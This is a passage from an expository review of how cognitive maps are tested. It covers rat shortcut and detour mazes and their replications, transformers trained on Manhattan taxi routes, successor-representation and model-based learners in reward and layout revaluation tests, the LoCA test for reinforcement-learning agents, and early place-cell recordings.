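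Small groups may account for some of the failures. If 36 per cent of rats take the shortcut, an experiment with four rats choosing among 12 paths will fail to show the preference more than half the time. But group size can't explain all the failures, because two of the closest replications, by Gentry and colleagues in 1947 and by Birch and Korn in 1958, copied both the apparatus and the training schedule and still found no shortcutting.

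The preference for neighbouring paths is hard to eliminate. In a circular maze, Gentry's group trained rats on a path that began by leading away from the food and the lamp. In the test, most rats chose the paths beside it, although these also led away from both. When another group closed the neighbouring paths, the rats took the next nearest. Across the 47 experiments, rats did not prefer the neighbouring path that crossed the old route. This counts against the psychologist David Olton's plausible suggestion that an animal whose path is blocked tries to rejoin it past the block. Untrained rats also favour the neighbouring paths, as long as the path used in training is still there, so part of the preference comes from the apparatus, perhaps from the alley's walls and their shadows.

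Nobody has found out why the 1946 rats behaved so differently. One later group counted a choice after a single foot, but the close replications, like the 1946 study, required a rat to run the whole six feet. No other laboratory used Tryon's rats. Most later rats were albinos, which see poorly, but pigmented rats did not take the shortcut either. The lamp is not a good explanation, because rats did not follow it when Gentry's group and Birch and Korn moved it. The 1946 rats may have been steering by their home cages. A year later Ritchie discovered that rats in another maze used the cages in the room to find their way, and the 1946 report does not mention where the cages were.

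Brain-damage studies add little support for the maze as a test of cognitive maps. In 1979 Carolyn Harley found that rats with hippocampal damage from before training spread their choices evenly, while rats damaged after training still took the shortcut more often than chance. These results are only weak evidence that the hippocampus builds the map but isn't needed to use it. The shortcut in her maze lay next to the trained path, and more than 90 per cent of 126 undamaged rats took one of the two arms beside that path. In her first experiment 12 of 17 undamaged rats took the shortcut, but in the second only 15 of 34 did. The rats damaged after training had also taken the test once already, so the paths were no longer new to them.

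Muir and Taube recorded head-direction cells, neurons that fire when the head points in a particular direction, in four rats over 16 tests. The rats chose the shortcut first in only one test, when two would be expected by chance, and made an average of 5.5 errors. The cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree between training and test, so the rats were evidently still oriented, and disorientation doesn't explain their errors. A stable sense of direction is only one part of a map, though, and no one seems to have recorded place cells in this maze.

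### People in the same maze

Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, built the maze in virtual reality and had 60 people search it for a packet of crisps. Each person walked the trained route seven times and then found it blocked, with 18 other corridors open. One group of 20 had only diffuse light. A second had a bright light above the goal throughout, as in 1946. A third had the same light during training, but it moved to the opposite side for the test.

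The group without a beacon did not choose the corridor that led to the goal. The group with the fixed light was more likely to choose a corridor in the right direction. When the light moved, people chose unsystematically and neither followed it nor went to the old goal, so they weren't simply walking toward the light. In a later virtual version, Doner and colleagues found a much stronger pull toward the light, even after it had moved.

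Afterward Wilson and Wilson put everyone back in the training maze and asked them to point to the goal and then draw a plan. Duvelle and Grieves report that the group with the fixed light, which took the shortcut most, pointed no better than the others, and that most people drew fairly accurate plans whichever corridor they had taken. They conclude that the maze does not measure spatial knowledge. Whether someone takes the shortcut is poor evidence of whether they have a map, since people who could point to the goal still walked down another corridor. The high virtual walls may have contributed to this, because nobody could see that the old route was gone.

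### Shortcuts without a map

Even clear evidence of shortcutting would not by itself show that an animal has a cognitive map. In 1996 the biologist Andrew Bennett listed three simpler explanations that researchers must rule out first.

A wild animal that seems to take a new shortcut may have used it before anyone was watching. Ruling this out requires tracking the animal beforehand.

The second is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. By the sunburst maze's published dimensions, the food was about 42 inches to the right of the table's centre and about 50 inches further on. That is roughly 40 degrees to the right of straight ahead, and path 6 pointed 40 degrees to the right. A rat that had added up its steps and turns would have known which way to go without knowing anything about the room. The four blind rats fit this explanation,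 and simulated agents without vision can also take shortcuts. But small errors build up with every turn, so path integration should have led some rats onto paths 5 and 7. In 1946, fewer rats took those two paths than chance predicts.

The third explanation is that the animal recognises a familiar landmark from a new angle, walks toward it, and from there finds the goal as it did before. In one study, an experimenter carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while hiding food, and they later took direct routes to the hiding places instead of retracing the walk. Bennett accepted that this was an impressive feat of memory, but pointed out that the chimpanzees could have gone from one known landmark to the next. Cartwright and Collett had already proposed a model that requires even less, in which an animal stores panoramic views, each paired with a direction and distance to the goal, and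 finds a new shortcut by adding two of these vectors.

Bennett surveyed the claims that insects, birds, rodents, primates and people have cognitive maps, and found none that ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks. He recommended dropping the term "cognitive map" altogether, which goes further than his argument supports. He showed only that the shortcut experiments up to then were inconclusive. Experimenters can rule out each alternative explanation, for example by carrying the animal to a new start in a covered box or by hiding the landmarks near the goal.

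This dispute has been most heated over honeybees. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees took new shortcuts between two feeding sites, and he concluded that they had a map. Several groups then tried to reproduce the result. They either failed or succeeded only where prominent landmarks near one site were visible from the other, as in Bennett's third explanation. The psychologist Randy Gallistel, however, accepted Gould's finding and argued that all animals have cognitive maps.

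Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a map. For Gallistel, an animal has a map if its nervous system records the geometry of its surroundings and it uses that record to plan its movements, so a bee steering by a remembered route has one. Tolman's kind of map has to support routes the animal hasn't learned. Randolf Menzel, whose group was among those that could not reproduce Gould's result, later tracked displaced bees by radar and came to believe that they have a map-like memory. Critics answered that a sun compass and remembered views could still explain the flights.

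### Place against response

The cross-shaped maze from Goodman's review, usually called the plus maze, is a more modest test because the experimenter changes only the starting point. A single choice then shows whether the rat goes to the same place or repeats the same turn.

An early version of this test had a flaw similar to that of the lamp in the sunburst maze. Blodgett and McCutchan (1948) kept the rat's starting point the same and moved the only landmark, a reflecting disc, to the other side of the room. Most of their rats repeated the old turn. But a rat that followed the disc would have counted as a place learner, although running toward a disc is a simple stimulus-response habit. Later experimenters surrounded the maze with many objects, left them in place, and changed the rat's starting point instead.

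Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, used this version to track individual rats as they shifted from navigating by place to navigating by habit. They gave the rats four trials a day and released them from the opposite arm on day 8, after 28 trials, and again on day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each of these probes, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences nerve cells. They injected the lidocaine into the hippocampus in some rats and into the dorsolateral caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, in others.

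| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | place | turn |
| Lidocaine in hippocampus | no preference | turn |
| Lidocaine in caudate nucleus | place | place |

The bottom right cell matters most for testing. By day 16 untreated rats repeated their old turn, but rats with the caudate nucleus silenced went to the correct place. Training had made the turn a habit without erasing the rats' knowledge of the place, so a failed probe after long training doesn't show that an animal has no map.

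The timing of trials has a similar effect. Goodman reports that rats learn the place version faster when trials are 30 seconds apart and the turning version faster when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart. The plus maze also does not rule out one of Bennett's explanations, that the animal recognizes a familiar landmark from a new angle. A rat can pass the test by heading for the window above the food arm, without knowing how anything else in the room is arranged.

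### Detours in a maze and in Manhattan

A detour test blocks a known route and leaves several others open. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik let rats learn three paths to the same food, one short, one medium and one long. The medium path rejoined the short one before the food, so a block beyond that junction closed both. A rat relying on habit should turn back from the short path and try the medium one, its second favourite, while a rat that knows how the paths connect should go straight to the long one. Most of the rats chose the long path, though Duvelle and Grieves note that critics have questioned this method too.

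Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ran a comparable test on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They turned Manhattan into a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and took start and end points from records of real taxi rides. They wrote out routes as sequences of directions such as "north, north-east, east" and trained transformers to predict the next direction, without giving them a map. Some were trained on shortest routes, some on slightly perturbed shortest routes, and some on random wandering.

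The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100 per cent of their predicted turns were legal, and they usually found the shortest route. But making legal turns is an easy standard to meet. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of Connect-4 played on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Columns are so rarely full that a program that picks one at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

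They proposed a stricter standard. L<sub>W</sub>(q) is the set of all sequences of directions that the streets allow from intersection q, and L<sub>m</sub>(s) is the set of all sequences the network treats as reasonably likely after a route s. The network has recovered the city's map if L<sub>m</sub>(s) = L<sub>W</sub>(q) for every intersection q and every route s that ends there. This suggests a "compression" test, which checks that the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and a "distinction" test, which checks that it accepts different ones when the routes end at different intersections.

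Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the routes a network produced. It looked little like Manhattan and included streets at impossible angles and flyovers over other streets. Detours also broke the networks' route planning. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reran the detour test and looked inside the networks. Instead of closing streets, they used software that overrode the network's choice at each step with a probability of three in four, making the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The software stopped interfering when the network had just enough moves left to reach its destination. No experiment on rats has used a comparable procedure. The network trained on random wandering still reached its destination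 on 63.1 per cent of rides, compared with 0.2 per cent for the one trained on perturbed shortest routes and none for the one trained on shortest routes.

The failures had different causes. In the random-wandering network, Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's current intersection from the internal activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to a different intersection, the next turn usually changed to suit it. This network therefore has a good map and fails mainly because it loses track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for another can replace it and produce a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly late in long rides when the taxi is still far from its destination,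 a situation that made up 0.1 per cent of the network's training.

Strengthening the correct position after every move raised detour success from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. That supports the diagnosis, though more than a quarter of the rides still failed. The compression test had a similar weakness. In all 146 pairs of routes the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had correctly placed both routes at the same corner. When they changed only the destination, moving it further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

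For the networks trained on shortest routes, the original conclusion looks right. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7 per cent of intersections to the same standard in one network and 17.1 per cent in the other. The second network was the same size as the one trained on random wandering, so the difference between them came from the training data. Tolman thought that repeating one path too often narrows an animal's map, and these networks were trained on routes across a whole city, but only the shortest ones.

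Other researchers have changed the training method instead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. It tests them on routes of up to 50 steps, compared with up to 100 in the tests by Vafa's group, so that failures reflect the map more than the route length. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on random wandering and found that this method raised detour success only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests networks that learn to predict several turns at once, but it trains them on shortest routes, so its results cannot be compared with those from random wandering.

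### Designing the test

The failures above suggest some rules for anyone who has to run a shortcut or detour test.

- Use a path the agent has never travelled, and be able to prove it. For an animal this means a record of its movements, and for a program a search of its training routes. Keep the new path well away from the trained one, or a preference for neighbouring paths will look like a shortcut.
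- Put no beacon at the goal. Surround the maze with several distant objects, take the home cages out of the room, and clean or swap the paths between animals. Move the most conspicuous object for one group and see whether its choices follow.
- Test from several starting points, including some from which the trained turn leads the wrong way. Carry the animal there in a covered box, so that it cannot get the answer by adding up its own steps.
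- Probe early in training as well as late, since habit can hide a map that the animal still has.
- Fix the scoring rules before the first trial: how far down a path counts as a choice, how long the animal has, which paths count, and what happens to animals that never choose. Run some untrained animals too, because their preferences are a better baseline than an even split. If choices really are even, 20 animals and 12 paths need at least five on the shortcut to bring the odds of a fluke below 5 per cent.
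- Count first choices only. After one unrewarded visit the path is no longer new, and the animal has learned something about it.
- With an artificial agent, keep test journeys within the range of distances it trained on, or report longer ones separately. Score legal moves and arrivals separately too, and when the agent fails, check whether it still had its position right.
- Where possible, add a second measure that doesn't depend on the agent's choice of path, such as asking people to point to the goal.

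## Testing a change of reward or of layout

Blodgett's rats found food in a maze they had already explored, while Tolman and Honzik's detour rats found a familiar path blocked. New food changes what a place is worth, and a block changes which place leads to which. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) sorts Tolman's experiments by this difference. Experimenters call tests of these two changes reward revaluation and transition revaluation. Learners that behave identically in an unchanged maze can pass one test and fail the other, so using both gives some idea of what an animal has stored as well as whether it adapts.

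### Three kinds of learner

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, review three kinds of learner that differ in what they store. The model-free learner is the one from the 14-unit maze, with its stored value Q(s, a) for each action a in each place s. Its rule now gains a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

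Choosing is quick, since the learner only compares a few stored numbers, but it has no record of where an action leads.

A model-based learner stores that record. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in place s leads to place s′, and R(s) is the reward in place s. From these it computes the value of a place when it needs it:

V(s) = R(s) + γ max Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the places an action might lead to, and the maximum picks the best action. Each value depends on the values of the places that come after it, so the learner must work back from the rewards or search forward from its current place. In a maze of 100 squares with four moves in each, one round of updating every square takes about 40,000 elementary steps, and the learner may need many rounds.

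The successor representation, the table of expected visits that Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, is a compromise between the two. Its entry M(s, x) is the number of visits to place x that the learner expects when it starts from s, with later visits discounted. To get a value, the learner multiplies the entries by the rewards:

V(s) = Σ M(s, x) R(x)

For the 100-square maze, that is 100 multiplications for each square the learner is considering. It can fill in the table with a rule much like the model-free one, counting visits instead of rewards:

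M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α [1(s = x) + γ M(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

Here 1(s = x) equals 1 if x is the place the learner is just leaving, and 0 otherwise. When the table has settled, M = I + γP + γ²P² + …, where I stands for the present place and P holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, given how the learner usually behaves. Because the table adds up the effects of one step, two steps and so on, one can no longer identify the individual doors from a single row. Some neuroscientists think place cells encode a table of this kind.

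### Six rooms

Imagine a building in which a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains 10 dollars. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains 50 dollars. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses this example as a prompt for language models, but it works for any learner. Suppose the learner has walked both routes until its stored numbers have stopped changing, and that γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. All three kinds of learner then value room 1 at 10 and room 2 at 50, so they choose room 2.

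Now the experimenter raises the money in room 5 to 100 dollars. Without letting the learner walk from the lobby, the experimenter puts it in room 3 and lets it walk on to room 5, then puts it in room 4 and lets it walk on to room 6, which still holds 50 dollars. Back in the lobby, the learner should choose room 1.

The model-free learner has raised the value of walking on from room 3 to 100. But it has not entered room 1 since the change, so its value for choosing room 1 is still 10 and it goes to room 2. In the successor learner's table, the row for room 1 has a 1 under rooms 1, 3 and 5. This learner has changed only R(5), which makes the value of room 1 0 + 0 + 100 = 100, so it chooses room 1. The model-based learner follows the doors from room 1 to the 100 dollars and makes the same choice.

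The second test restores everything to the original state and then swaps two doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Again the learner finds this out only from rooms 3 and 4. Room 1 now leads to the 50 dollars. The model-free learner still has 10 stored for room 1 and 50 for room 2. The successor learner has corrected its rows for rooms 3 and 4, but its row for room 1 still lists rooms 1, 3 and 5, so it still values room 1 at 10. Only the model-based learner combines the old fact that room 1 leads to room 3 with the new fact that room 3 leads to room 6.

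| Learner | Value of rooms 1 and 2 before | After room 5 rises to 100 | After the doors swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 50: picks 2 | 10 and 50: picks 2 | 10 and 50: picks 2 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 50: picks 2 | 100 and 50: picks 1 | 10 and 50: picks 2 |
| Model-based | 10 and 50: picks 2 | 100 and 50: picks 1 | 50 and 10: picks 1 |

The result depends on starting the learner in rooms 3 and 4 after the change, because a model-free learner that makes even a few complete runs through room 1 will also begin to correct its values. The test also needs a control, because an animal that switches to the other door whenever it notices something new would pass both versions. Raising room 5 to 30 dollars would reveal such an animal, since room 2 would still be the better choice.

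### A reward where the learner never went

The successor learner in the example passes the reward test partly because rooms 1, 3 and 5 form a corridor with no choices. Suppose room 1 also had a side door to an empty room 7, so the learner stopped going there after a few visits. The experimenter then puts 100 dollars in room 7 and lets the learner find it there. In the learner's row for room 1, the entry for room 7 is close to zero, so multiplying it by 100 adds almost nothing to the value of room 1. The learner fails even though only the reward has changed. Researchers call this policy revaluation, because the table describes only the policy, or way of choosing actions, that the learner had when it filled the table in.

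Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested this case alongside the two standard ones in an experiment. They also found that the predictions are less clear-cut than a six-room example suggests. In their simulations of a ten-place task, successor learners showed the predicted pattern of passing the reward tests and failing the others only when they discounted distant rewards heavily. With weak discounting they failed every test, as a model-free learner would. Researchers who want to recognise a successor learner by its pattern of errors should therefore first simulate the actual task over a range of values for γ.

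### Replay

The predictions in the table are for a learner that does nothing between visiting room 3 and returning to the lobby, but learners can use that time to learn. Richard Sutton's Dyna method, which Russek and colleagues build on, stores each step the learner has taken and later applies the same learning rule to the stored steps, as if the learner were walking through the building again.

Suppose the model-free learner has a learning rate of 1 and, after the reward change, a value of 100 for walking on from room 3. If it replays the step from room 1 to room 3, the value of walking on from room 1 also becomes 100. If it then replays the step from the lobby to room 1, the value of choosing room 1 becomes 100, and it passes the test. If it replays the steps in the opposite order, it has to go through them twice.

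Replay repairs the successor table after the door swap in the same way. The row for room 3 now lists rooms 3 and 6. Replaying the step from 1 to 3 changes the row for room 1 to rooms 1, 3 and 6, which makes room 1 worth 50. Replaying the step from 2 to 4 makes room 2 worth 10. The model-free learner can also pass this test by replay.

A learner that passes both tests may not have looked ahead when it chose. It still must have stored which room led to which, either as a model or as remembered steps, and that is most of what a cognitive map requires. The tests can't show whether the learner combined this information when it chose or earlier. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* describes a test on 24 people, who played a thief choosing which buildings to rob, and concludes that people do some of this work away from the task. An experimenter can shorten the pause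 before the test or fill it with something distracting, but can't switch off replay in a person, which is easy to do in a program.

### What people do

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran both tests on people in two experiments. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a different reward. They then saw each sequence only from the second picture onward. In one condition the two rewards were swapped, and in the other the two final pictures were swapped. At the end, participants said which of the two opening pictures they preferred. A purely model-based learner should adapt equally well to both changes, a model-free learner to neither, and a successor learner only to the swapped rewards.

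People adapted better to the change of reward than to the change of layout. Momennejad and colleagues take this difference as evidence that people use a successor table. People may not rely on the table alone, since some looking ahead or replay could make up for its faults.

A model-based learner would also show this gap if it updated its reward estimates faster than its record of what leads to what.

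Musial and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 520 people online, half of them heavy drinkers. Participants chose paths through ten places in a virtual apartment, looking for cash, or in a virtual bar, looking for their favourite drink. They had 24 runs to learn the best path. They then made nine runs that began halfway along, where they met one of several changes, and finally five choices from the beginning without feedback. In a control condition, the new reward did not alter the best path. The researchers reasonably excluded anyone who had not learned the best path before the change, since people can't give up a path they never preferred.

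Neither a model-free learner, nor a standard model-based one, nor a mixture of the two could explain the choices. The best candidate was an unusual successor table, which lists the places a person would reach by wandering at random. This table gives some weight to room 7 in the example above, so a person using it can take advantage of a reward behind a neglected door. A model-based learner that learns rewards faster than layouts could not be ruled out. In the bar, both heavy and light drinkers relied less on the successor-like strategy and more on model-free habits. The problem had the same structure there, so the setting influenced the result, and anyone comparing two groups should test them in the same setting.

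### People at a roadblock

Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer (2017), in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*, tested people with a detour that required longer routes. Participants moved a marker around a four-by-seven grid with invisible obstacles. They earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost one point for most steps, but a few squares usually took away much more, up to 75 points, so the shortest path was often a bad one. After 120 practice trials and a paid pretest, the researchers blocked the best path in a third of the trials. Participants found the block only by running into it.

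Most participants found the best remaining path. In the first experiment, 17 of 19 did so in at least 10 of the 13 blocked trials. In the second, which had more paths to choose from, 27 of 36 did so, seven settled on the next best path and two did not adapt. In both experiments the start, the goal and the block were the same in all 13 trials, so a participant could get the first three wrong, learn the detour by trial and error, and still pass. The third experiment is a better test because it varied the start and the goal. Five of its 32 participants planned well until they needed detours, which they could not find.

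The researchers compared 12 models of how people choose. In the practice trials, a mixture of successor and model-based learning usually gave the best fit, with nearly all the weight on the successor part. They then used the fitted models, unchanged, to predict the blocked trials. In the second and third experiments, the plain model-based learner predicted these trials better than the mixture did. In the first experiment, a simple successor model that looked for the shortest path did best in both phases, though that grid had only three routes.

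The mixture failed because practice in an unchanging grid had provided no evidence about which of its two models people would use when the grid changed. At the square in front of the block, the successor model still gave a probability of 0.63 to moving into the block, while the model-based learner gave 0.03. A model's good fit to ordinary navigation is therefore weak evidence of how the subject will cope with a detour.

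### Rats and people in one changing maze

de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, gave nine rats and 18 people the same problem. The rats ran on a square platform two metres wide made of 100 removable tiles, and people walked through a virtual copy of it. One tile held a hidden reward, chocolate milk for the rats and money for the people, and a dark curtain along one side was the only landmark. After training on the complete platform, the researchers removed tiles to leave gaps that neither species could cross. They used 25 layouts with ten trials each, and gave the subject 45 seconds to reach the goal.

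The researchers controlled for the cues that spoiled the sunburst maze experiment. They rubbed chocolate milk into the wells of the other tiles so that the goal could not be found by smell. They rotated the curtain and the goal together by 90 degrees between sessions. Thick virtual fog kept people from seeing gaps until they were next to them.

People reached the goal more often than rats and took more direct routes, but both improved over the ten trials on each layout, and both sometimes took a nearly perfect route on the first trial. The researchers then made simulated learners follow each subject's actual path and calculated how likely each learner was to make the same move at every step. The successor learner matched best in 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. The model-free learner matched worst overall. When it navigated on its own, it did worse as the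 ten trials went on, staying near the barrier that blocked its old route.

The model-based learner was the best navigator. It reached the goal more often than the rats throughout, and more often than people in the first five trials on a layout. People's paths most resembled its paths in those first five trials and the successor learner's in the last five. With practice, people may have shifted from planning to a method that needs less computation, but the change may also be due to difficulty, because later trials started from places that needed more roundabout routes.

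These comparisons favour a successor table over the rather extreme alternatives that the researchers tried. Their model-based learner always found the shortest route on its current record of the maze and never forgot a gap it had seen. A rat that plans with an incomplete map would match that learner badly and might look more like a successor learner, which also makes mistakes after a change and corrects them gradually. All the simulated learners knew exactly which tile they were on, whereas the animals had to work it out. The researchers also left out replay, to keep the learners' predictions from varying at random, so the study doesn't show whether a learner with replay would have fitted the animals' behaviour even better.

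Fakhari and colleagues found that people look like model-based learners at a detour, while de Cothi and colleagues found that they look more like successor learners. The tasks differ enough to explain this disagreement. Fakhari's participants had practised for more than 120 trials on a small grid before a single path closed, while de Cothi's faced a rearranged maze every ten trials. I would expect people to plan better in Fakhari's task, since they know more about the alternative routes.

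### Moving the reward for an artificial agent

The obvious way to test a program is to move the reward and count how long it takes to relearn, but relearning speed depends on exploration as well as on the use of old knowledge. Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, trained agents in small grid mazes for 10,000 runs, moved the goal, and trained them for 10,000 more. Agents with a successor table adapted in far fewer runs than model-free agents, but they first had to find the new goal by exploring. In the hardest maze, an agent that could also repeat a move several times in a row relearned about 3.5 times faster than the next best, probably because it travelled further while searching.

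A test called LoCA, short for Local Change Adaptation, removes the search. Harm van Seijen and colleagues devised it in 2020, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified it. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave, like a room with a one-way door. The test has three phases:

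- In phase 1, T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent starts from anywhere and learns to head for T1 from most places.
- In phase 2, T1 pays only 1. The agent starts inside the zone around T1 every time, so it sees nothing else. From everywhere outside the zone, it should now head for T2.
- In phase 3, the rewards stay as they are and the agent again starts from anywhere.

In each phase, the researchers test the agent from starting points all over the environment. The agent counts as adaptive if it scores close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it fails phase 1, the test is inconclusive, since the agent never learned the original task. Phase 3 helps explain a failure in phase 2, because an agent that also does badly in phase 3 may have stopped learning altogether.

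This is the six-room reward test in a larger space. Van Seijen's group had already found that MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it, did not adapt effectively. Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a world model from images, on moving the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets. Both agents learned phase 1, but neither adapted in phase 2.

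### Why a model was not enough

To find out why, Wan and colleagues built three small agents that learn a model of a grid maze and store a value for each square. All three learned phase 1 about equally fast, but only one passed phase 2. After every move, that agent updated the value of a randomly chosen square, using its model to look one step ahead from there. The lower reward could therefore affect the values of squares the agent had not visited recently.

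Another agent was the same except that it updated only the value of the square it was standing on. In phase 2 it stood only on squares near T1, so its values everywhere else stayed out of date. Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's failure, since MuZero also updates values only for situations it has visited.

The remaining agent's model predicted where the agent would be two moves later, given only the first move. The prediction depended on the agent's habits for the second move, and in phase 1 those habits had led to T1. Outside the zone, nothing in phase 2 corrected the model, so it kept predicting moves toward T1. A successor table has the same weakness over many more steps, so it fails when a reward is placed behind a neglected door.

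A higher score in phase 2 did not necessarily mean that an agent had adapted. An ordinary model-free agent scored higher than the two model-based agents that failed, because it kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while they mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 had a different problem, which came from the large store of past experience used to train their models. When the researchers left the store alone, it was full of records from phase 1, when T1 gave a reward of 4, and DreamerV2 was still overestimating the reward at T1 in phase 3. When they replaced its contents at the start of phase 2 with 50 runs of random movement, the model learned the new reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

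### Repairs

Wan and colleagues avoided the problem by not using neural networks. They modified an older version of Dyna, whose simple model keeps knowledge about different situations mostly separate, so that it planned from situations it had encountered. This version adapted almost perfectly in a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. The same method with neural networks did not, even with the best settings they could find.

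*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) keeps the neural networks but changes the replay buffer. When the agent records a new experience, it deletes old ones from the same neighbourhood and keeps the rest. This removes the outdated rewards at T1 while letting the agent still train on its experiences of T2. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) divides the environment among several models, so that learning in one region doesn't overwrite another. It also introduces harder versions of the LoCA test. One has random rewards, and another adds changes in where actions lead, which brings LoCA closer to a test of layout as well as reward.

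The repairs suggest that the original agents failed less because they lacked a map than because they could not keep it accurate in one place without making it less accurate in another. An agent can also pass without planning a route at the moment of choice. The small agent that passed had a model and used it, but when choosing a move it looked only one step ahead and relied on stored values that it had been refreshing in the background.

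## Place cells and grid cells as evidence for a map

Anyone with access to an artificial agent's code can see whether it stores a model of its maze. Nobody can read a rat's brain that way, but neuroscientists can record single neurons while the rat walks around, and some of those neurons fire according to where it is. People often describe them as Tolman's map, found in the brain at last. That description runs together three claims that need different evidence:

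- The firing of the cells correlates with the animal's position.
- The cells together encode relations between places, such as how far apart two places are or which leads to which.
- The animal uses this activity to choose its routes.

Decades of recordings support a correlation between the firing of place and grid cells and an animal's location. The evidence that these cells represent spatial relations between places is good but messier than the early theory predicted, and fairly few experiments directly test whether the cells guide an animal's choices.

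### Eight cells out of 76

For *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) lowered fine metal electrodes into the hippocampus of 23 rats, using a small device fixed to each rat's skull. An electrode picks up a brief electrical spike whenever a neuron next to it fires. Each rat was on a raised 24 by 36 centimetre platform, with a white curtain around three sides and a view of the laboratory on the fourth. The researchers watched it walk, eat, groom and sleep, and tried to make each neuron fire with clicks, smells, touches and moving stripes.

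Of the 76 neurons, 21 fired during particular movements, 14 seemed to follow arousal or attention, two were related to the rat's expectations, and the researchers could not interpret another 31. The remaining eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way. The clearest of these fired only when the rat was at one of two neighbouring positions and an experimenter was holding it firmly by the shoulders. This neuron stopped firing when the lights went out.

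A neuron that fires in one spot may be responding only to something the rat can see, smell or hear from there. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky rotated the platform in case the rat was smelling or feeling something on it, turned off noisy equipment and covered parts of the view, and the cells mostly kept their preferences. Two cells lost theirs after drastic changes such as removing the curtain, but the rats then explored as if they had never been there before. The researchers suspected that each cell relied on several cues and could do without any one of them. O'Keefe and Conway (1978) later confirmed this for some cells, which kept their preferred area when any two of four controlled cues were present.

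Today an experimenter usually films a rat foraging for scattered food, splits the floor into small squares, and divides the number of spikes a cell fires in each square by the time the rat spent there. The area where the rate is high is the cell's place field. In an open space a place cell generally fires whichever way the rat is facing, but on a narrow track most fire in only one direction of travel. Neuroscientists have since found similar cells in mice, bats, monkeys and people, so the correlation with position is no longer in doubt.

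### O'Keefe and Nadel's theory

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky already cited Tolman and proposed that the hippocampus holds the map. O'Keefe and Nadel developed the idea in their 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. In their summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) complain that Tolman had used the notion loosely, and they define a map as a set of representations of places, connected by the distances and directions between them. The animal works these out from its own movements as it explores. Two or three stimuli in a particular arrangement are enough to identify a place, and an animal with a map can travel between places by any available route.

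They contrasted the map with two simpler strategies. An animal can approach or avoid a particular object ("go to the light"), or it can make a particular movement at a cue ("turn right at the corner"). They proposed that these strategies depend on other parts of the brain and change gradually with practice, whereas the map incorporates new information at once. An animal without a hippocampus should therefore lose its knowledge of places and its urge to explore, but keep its habits.

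O'Keefe and Nadel's most striking prediction was that damage to the hippocampus would sometimes improve learning. In "two-way avoidance", a rat has to run to the other half of a box to escape a shock, then on the next trial run back to where it was last in danger, which a rat with a map should be reluctant to do. In the experiments they reviewed, rats with hippocampal damage almost always learned this task faster than healthy rats. That fits the theory well, but these rats are also unusually active, so they would cross the box more often whatever they remembered.

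Many of the experiments O'Keefe and Nadel reviewed had the same limitation as the mazes of Tolman's day, since a rat could solve them with or without a map. They noted that only a probe test can show whether a rat is using a map, and that researchers had rarely run one on brain-damaged animals.

### A compass and a grid

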